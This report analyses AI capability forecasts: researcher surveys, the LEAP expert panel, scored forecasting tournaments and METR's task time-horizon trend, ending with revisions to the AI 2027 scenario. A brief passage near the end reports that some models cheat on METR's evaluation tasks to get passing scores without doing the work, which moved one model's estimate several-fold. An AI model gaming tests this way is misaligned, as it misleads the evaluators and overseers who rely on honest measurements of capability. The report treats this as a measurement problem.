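| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 |
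| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | Not asked | Not asked | 2035 |
| Research and write such a paper | Not asked | Not asked | 2042 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 |

The change from 2037 to 2045 in the theorem row may come entirely from the difference between the two methods, so it does not show that confidence fell between 2022 and 2023.

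The method of analysis can change a forecast considerably. Alexander reports that the 2016 survey's forecast for AI writing a bestseller was 2046, while Grace and colleagues give 2049 and Baobao Zhang and colleagues give 2059. The 2016 respondents answered only once, so the three dates most likely differ because the analysts selected or combined the answers differently. The 2016 forecasts for full automation of labour also differ. Grace and colleagues report a median answer of 100 years, which would be 2116, but the headline forecast was 2138. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, the bestseller forecast was 2034, which is 25 years earlier than their figure for 2016 but only 12 years earlier than Alexander's.

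The later research dates are also odd given the forecast for all tasks. In 2023, respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, three years after it could do every task better than people. These forecasts don't quite contradict each other, because people can't reliably solve those problems either. Experts also disagree about AI's chances of solving them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%.

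### Grading the milestones that have come due

Alexander graded the 2016 survey's forecasts for its 32 milestones against AI progress as of 2023. He counted six that AI had reached earlier than the median forecast and six that came late or were still overdue. He found the accuracy "mind-boggling" because the panel had predicted that AI would be able to write a high-school history essay in 2023.

His table also suggests that the researchers were too optimistic about the milestones they expected soonest. Eleven had median dates of 2023 or earlier. By his grades, AI reached two of them on time (the essay, and poker good enough to win the World Series), three up to a year late, and six not at all. If the panel had been well calibrated, about half of the eleven would have happened by their dates. Several milestones the researchers expected later arrived early. The two kinds of error balance out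 in the total, but someone who used the list to decide what to prepare for first would have prepared for the wrong things.

The 2022 survey did worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, all earlier than the 2022 panel had forecast and eight of them outside its 90% range. Some of the nine had already been reached when the respondents answered. For instance, the panel expected AI to beat top poker players in 2027, but an AI called Pluribus had done so in 2019. AI Impacts had kept such items so that the two surveys would match, and respondents may have suspected a trick or assumed they had misunderstood the question.

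ChatGPT is a cleaner test because it came out three months after the survey closed. Alexander's three judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which the panel expected milestones to be met also barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

Alexander suspects that researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something difficult but in sight, and give the same number again in later surveys. If so, the predicted dates would move later by the time elapsed between surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, about halfway between that pattern and no change.

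Several grades need updating for 2026. Language models now routinely translate between major languages as well as a fluent amateur, which Alexander had marked as unmet, so the 2016 forecast of 2023 was only slightly early. In November 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. Even if one discounts a company's own result on questions that were already public, 2051 looks far too late for the Putnam and 2027 looks like a good forecast. The 2066 forecast for publishable theorems also looks much too late, because AI systems were already producing new research-level proofs in 2026.

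The predicted dates for both 2016 forecasts about songs fall this year. Ordinary listeners often can't tell AI music from human music, so the date for an indistinguishable song was probably about right, though a strict test would have devoted fans compare the song with new work by the same artist. The top-40 milestone is harder to judge, because a good enough song may not chart if no label promotes it, and a song can chart because people are curious about music made by AI.

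The researchers' forecasts were decades too late for mathematics and too early for household robots, phone banking and some video games. This weakly supports the idea that AI will master written and symbolic work before physical work, but it gives no reason to trust any particular date.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

The response rate was about 21% for the 2016 survey, 17% for 2022, 15% for 2023 and 10% for the latest one. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted that surveys with such low response rates are worth much, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the invitation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm.

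AI Impacts replies that the response rate is normal for a survey of this size, and that a comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so the content presumably did not put them off. The organisers also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe, the same as respondents overall.

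This is a good answer to the charge that worried people inflated the estimates of risk, but it tells us little about dates, because someone could expect unusually fast progress without being worried about it. There is less evidence on dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the other respondents did. Correcting for their low response rate would move the combined date slightly earlier.

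The sample may also be skewed in the same direction because it includes too few staff from the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the organisers think these staff are under-represented because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from such companies and from universities, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. Company staff have seen unreleased systems, but they also stand to gain financially and professionally from fast progress, so including more of them might not make the survey more accurate.

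Another weakness is that the respondents lack forecasting experience. Grace and colleagues admit that respondents who disagree this widely can't all be close to the truth, but point out that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works when the errors are independent, but here question wording shifts whole groups of respondents in the same direction, and a larger sample doesn't remove this error.

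### What the surveys leave out about law

None of the 32 milestones repeated across the surveys from 2016 to 2023 concerns lawmaking, and neither do the four occupations for which respondents estimated automation dates. Lawmaking is included only implicitly, in questions about "every task" or "all occupations", and for those questions respondents were told to disregard whether the automation would be adopted.

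The nearest thing to evidence is a 2023 write-in question about which occupation would be among the last to become automatable. The organisers grouped the answers by job family, using O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment and media with 39. Legal work did not make the top five, though O*NET files legislators under management. The respondents named their own kind of work most often, perhaps because they know its difficulties best. Many of them would presumably have seen more obstacles in drafting a statute if they had experience of it.

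## Forecasting panels and platforms whose answers are scored

A forecasting panel questions the same people repeatedly, sets the rule for resolving each question in advance, and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. AI Impacts, by contrast, surveys researchers every year or two and doesn't reward them for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, launched a forecasting panel called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025.

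### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts recruited from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

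These comparison groups help separate what experts know from what any careful forecaster would guess. In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though the experts tended to expect slightly faster progress. The public expected slower progress than the experts on most questions. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers. This makes it less likely that AI Impacts' dates depend on how many company staff reply, but the evidence is limited because only about a quarter of LEAP's industry group worked at one of five leading AI companies.

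The institute uses the Brier score for probabilities. For quantities, each forecaster gives a middle estimate, a low estimate that the outcome should fall below only a quarter of the time, and a high estimate that it should exceed only a quarter of the time. If *q* is the estimate, *y* the outcome and *τ* the share of outcomes that should fall below the estimate (0.25 for the low one), the penalty is

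- *τ*(*y* − *q*) if the outcome is above the estimate
- (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if the outcome is below it

For example, the median expert's low estimate for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 was 9%. The penalty on that estimate will be 0.75 × 4 = 3 if the true share is 5%, but 0.25 × 4 = 1 if it is 13%. As with the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

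The institute settles questions from public data where possible. Otherwise it asks the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the due date, so expert opinion decides some outcomes. Careful wording doesn't always prevent ambiguity. The institute dropped a question about AI in American classrooms because respondents had read it in opposing ways.

### Research, media and law

In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered the science questions in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In the first wave, the median forecast was that AI would score 75% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Both forecasts already look low, given the research-level proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

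The panel's other science forecasts are mostly about AI assisting people. Experts expected the share of "AI-engaged" papers in physics, materials science and medicine to rise from about 3% in 2022 to about 30% in 2030. A paper counts if its abstract contains a keyword for current AI methods, so the share could reach 30% even if people still ran every study.

Experts disagreed most visibly about medicines. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to earn at least half of the sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. A drug counts as AI-discovered if developers made significant use of AI in work that probably wouldn't have happened without post-2022 methods, which could include a drug whose developers checked every step.

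LEAP's first three waves had no question about lawmaking or about how much of the world's music, writing or film AI will produce. These fields appear only in three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Field | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews; people still make the breakthroughs | Automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid improvements | Projects that took years take days, weeks or months |
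| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels fit for a mainstream publisher after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer or Booker Prize quality |
| Music | A song as good as a major label's | A song as good as the labels' best | An album of the standard that wins a Grammy |
| Film | Not covered | Not covered | An engaging two-hour film of the AI's own novel |
| Legal work | Not covered | Not covered | AI at least as good as any paralegal |

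The scenarios cover capability and cost but not adoption. An AI system must be about as reliable as professionals who do the same work, and its computing can't cost more than a 2025 professional's salary for the same time. The question writers, not the panel, assumed that AI would make songs as good as a major label's even in the slow scenario. Respondents had to judge each scenario as a whole, so their answers don't provide a separate forecast for novels or films.

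### A share of votes mistaken for a probability

In the first wave, respondents estimated what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI. On average, experts answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress. The first edition of Murphy and colleagues' paper presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario.

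An expected share of votes differs from a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and nearly everyone else "moderate" would answer 23%, even though she gives "rapid" no chance of winning the vote. An expert who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does could give the same answer. Readers can't tell from the published average which of these views the experts held. A scenario can also be the best match without coming true in detail, so panelists could vote for "rapid" even if AI wasn't writing prize-worthy novels.

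Readers raised both problems within two weeks of the paper's release in November 2025. The institute then corrected the text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still repeated the "23% chance" in a December commentary.

### When the panel expects general AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

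The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A system could therefore qualify and still be too expensive to replace anyone. The definition presumably covers the work of novelists, composers and people who draft statutes, but it excludes hands-on laboratory work.

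The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing at some point this century. Someone who shared both median views would give agreement a 20% chance by 2039, 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts an even chance at about 2057. This is only a rough guide, because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

LEAP's milestone should be easier to reach than AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence, since it excludes physical work and allows a higher cost. But LEAP's date for a 50% chance of reaching it is about fifteen years later than the 2042 in AI Impacts' latest survey. Part of the gap may come from asking when a panel will agree, instead of when the technology will exist, and part from asking different people. Careful resolution rules haven't removed the disagreement between surveys.

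Many of the same people answer each wave of LEAP, so changes in their views can be separated from changes in the sample. The first and eighth waves both included a question about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology like electricity and 9 for one like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute regards the question as inherently subjective, so these answers will never be scored.

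Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and revise them at any time, has asked about general AI for longer. Its question about the "first general AI system" requires the system to pass tests such as assembling a model car with a robot and holding a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine. The median forecast was around mid-century in 2021 but moved to the early 2030s after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It has since shifted in both directions, and in mid-2026 it was slightly later than at the end of 2024.

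Passing a fixed set of tests is easier than beating top professionals in every office job, which probably explains much of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP. The median recently moved to later dates while AI systems were still improving quickly, so its earlier fall is a poor guide to where it will go next.

### Forecasts that have come due

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts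 had each assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
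| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, probabilities of 2.3% and 8.6% for an event that happened get Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. However, these four surprises aren't independent evidence, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million; the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts were closer on AI and further off on climate technology, as would happen if they simply expected more from technology in general than the superforecasters did.

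Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says the rules did well partly because some questions were about rare events and slow-moving quantities. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not demonstrably better than extending the trend.

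LEAP's forecasters have also underestimated AI. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast.

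That result comes from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post. Earlier leading models had solved one each and three between them, so the jump from one to five added only two problems to those AI models could already solve. The set also changes over time, and later models could do worse on a harder set. The question will still resolve at 33% or more, because it asks for the highest score.

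AI models have also nearly reached the task length that experts forecast for the end of 2026. In the eighth wave, the institute asked about the 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI model completes four times out of five. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

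Superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts on this question. Their median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters may have learned from the earlier misses, but those in LEAP are not necessarily the same people who took part in the tournament.

### Forecasts of the economy in 2050

Economists expect a fairly recognisable economy in 2050 even if AI becomes very capable by 2030. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, using scenarios similar to LEAP's.

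If AI progress is rapid, experts forecast annual economic growth of about 4%, and economists 3.5%. The share of adults in work or looking for it would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts attributed roughly half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Without assuming a particular scenario, the median respondent in each group forecast growth of 2.5%, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

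Economists expected economic growth to stay near its past trend even though, on average, they gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, possible infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the long run comes more from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy than from different views of how soon it will arrive. For example, two economists could each give rapid progress a 20% chance, yet one might expect it to bring 6% growth and the other 3%. If this finding is right, most of the disagreement about 2050 would remain even if experts agreed completely about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

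The expert groups were small, with 69 economists, 27 industry specialists, 25 policy experts and 38 superforecasters, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to Swedroe's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, so the answers predate most of the new models of 2026.

A later LEAP wave, in June and July 2026, produced a somewhat higher growth forecast. The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Chicago ones, which cover only the United States. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert also expected annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS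 and malaria to fall to 500,000 by 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million under slow. Many forecasters still doubted that AI-discovered treatments would matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high even where treatments exist.

### From short-range scores to mid-century

The scored results give some reason to expect capabilities sooner than the panels do. Forecasters in 2022 and 2025 underestimated progress on mathematics and programming tests, and anyone who chose 2050 for general AI because they expected slow progress on such tests should now choose an earlier date. But the experts who answered the eighth wave knew about most of these misses, so they have probably already made some of that correction. Correcting for the same errors again would count them twice.

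It is harder to draw conclusions about social change, because benchmark scores measure capability and not adoption. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster argues that AI capability is growing faster than people are putting it to use. He expected driverless cars to provide less than 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, because companies must expand city by city and deal with each city's regulations. His forecast could be wrong, but higher benchmark scores alone would not show that.

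Readers also can't use the scores to decide whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk by 2100. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

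AI systems may eventually provide better forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median public forecaster fell from second place to 22nd in about a year on ForecastBench, which compares AI and human forecasts. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they had come close, and that the best AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on ForecastBench.

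Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters expected AI to win early on ForecastBench but thought this would mean little in practice. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but there are independent reasons to be cautious about AI forecasts on long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Forecasting growth in 2050 under rapid AI progress means answering a conditional question, and one that looks much further ahead than any on which AI forecasters have a record.

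Evidence from scored forecasts of adoption should come sooner. LEAP's median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from about 0.3% in late 2024, and generative AI to assist 18% of work hours, up from about 4%. If both forecasts prove far too low, that would suggest forecasters underestimate AI's adoption as well as its test performance. If they prove too high while benchmark scores keep beating expectations, forecasts of slower social change will look more credible.

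## Extending measured trends in AI capability

Besides asking people what they expect of AI, forecasters can measure what AI systems could do at several past dates, fit a line to the results and extend it. The best-known forecasts of this kind extend METR's time horizon, the measure of task length that LEAP's panel had to forecast.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program to do it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

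The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The first version used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all.
2. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, using human performance as the pass mark.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))). Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.
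4. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

For example, an agent with a horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.86 has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, not how long an AI system can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

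### How fast the horizon has grown

In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of later models in January on a larger set of 228 tasks, and added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
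| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

A correction in March 2026 cut the January values for recent models by up to 20%.

The doubling time of the horizon depends on the year from which the trend is measured. It is about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A 196-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by a little under four each year, and an 89-day doubling time by about seventeen. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, and on METR's older task set the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

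Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it at 4 and 4.5 months respectively in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In November METR published results from a set of longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal, relying on a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

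*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI models, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth after GPT-4 therefore took little improvement in ability. But the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 happened entirely above 30 minutes, and the horizon still doubled about every 113 days.

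### Extending the line

Going from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 to one of 2,000 hours, roughly a work-year, takes about seven doublings (log₂(2,000 ÷ 16)).

| Assumed doubling time | When the horizon reaches a work-year |
|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 |
| 4 months, with each doubling a tenth shorter than the last | End of 2027 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 |
| 196 days | End of 2029 |
| 4 months, with each doubling a fifth longer than the last | Mid-2030 |

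In the accelerating version, each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in mid-2029. But for models up to March 2025, METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about six months after the starting date, provides a rough check of these lines. By then the horizon should have reached about 31 hours if it doubled every 196 days, 45 hours if it doubled every four months and 67 hours if it doubled every 89 days. A 40-hour working week is closest to the four-month line. The check is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then and 16 hours was only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

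Progress has already outpaced METR's first extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the time horizon would pass 167 hours, or one work-month, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even if it doubles only every 196 days, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach that length in January 2028.

Extending the same calculation to 2050 gives an absurd horizon of some 18 billion work-years, or about five years of labour by everyone now employed on Earth. This assumes a doubling every seven months, or about 41 doublings by then. Nobody has performed a single task of that size, so nobody could time one. METR also counts only coherent tasks that people can't easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.

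METR's method will stop working long before 2050. A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it, and it can then no longer show how much better the next model is. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the 228-task set as "now nearly saturated" only weeks after the set's release, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable. Longer tasks help for a while, but timing thirty year-long tasks with three people attempting each would take 90 years of skilled work. The horizon reaches a work-year by 2030 in every row of the table, so the trend shows roughly when the method will stop working but very little about 2050.

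### From software to laboratories and parliaments

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. METR measures their length by timing people who know less about the work than an employee would. When METR tested contractors on problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

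The trend might still carry over to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with areas such as self-driving and ordinary computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, though from different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If growth continues, even gaps that large would delay a domain by only a few years. A domain a thousandfold behind another would need ten doublings to reach the other's current level, which would take a little over three years at four months per doubling, or a little over five years at 196 days.

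That argument depends on the same growth rate in every field, but nobody has measured a time horizon for running a biology laboratory or passing a law. It is unclear how anyone would, because the time these tasks take people would be a poor guide to their difficulty. A cell culture that takes six weeks to grow may need only a few hours of skilled work, and a bill can spend most of its two years in parliament waiting for votes, consultations and bargains.

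Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved about as quickly on both. This is decent evidence that the trend holds for somewhat messier programming, but weaker evidence about work that needs a person to judge the result, because a program could score even the messiest tasks.

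In METR's November update, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful, and models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research institute Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

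A single round of tests can't show how fast models are improving at work that is hard to judge, but there is a reason to expect slower progress there than in coding and mathematics. Much of the recent gain in those two fields came from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers during post-training. This is much harder to do when success is vague or takes years to appear, as with choosing a research direction, drafting a good statute or writing a good novel.

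### Success rates, long tasks and cheating

A 50% success rate is too low for most uses unless someone checks the work. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, although both had grown at almost the same rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones. By METR's formula, if the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is roughly 200 times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than five minutes.

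Failures are unevenly spread across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only on the tasks with mixed results, and only if someone could recognise a correct answer.

The longest tasks also have the weakest human data. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double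 every four months, that shift would move a forecast date by about five months.

Cheating creates a larger uncertainty, because some models find a way to get a passing score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

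Errors of this kind are serious when assessing what AI can do today, but they matter much less for a forecast of 2050. If the horizon doubles every four months, even a hundredfold overestimate of it would delay a milestone by only about two years. The forecast depends far more on whether the growth lasts.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most influential forecast built on this trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate coding and then AI research, which leads quickly to superintelligence.

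The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* was months too early at first. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter replied that the curve showed four hours for the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview came close to that in the spring of 2026, with 3.1 hours.

The forecasters have since changed their dates several times. They use two milestones. An "automated coder" exists when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

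| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

Much of the change in April came from two inputs. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He lowered the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Assuming a constant doubling time, a starting horizon of 3.1 hours in March 2026 and 2,000 hours to a work-year, these two judgements move the projected date for an automated coder from early 2031 to spring 2029.

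By August the group thought the method had "huge weaknesses" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They didn't know which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much the trend should accelerate. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

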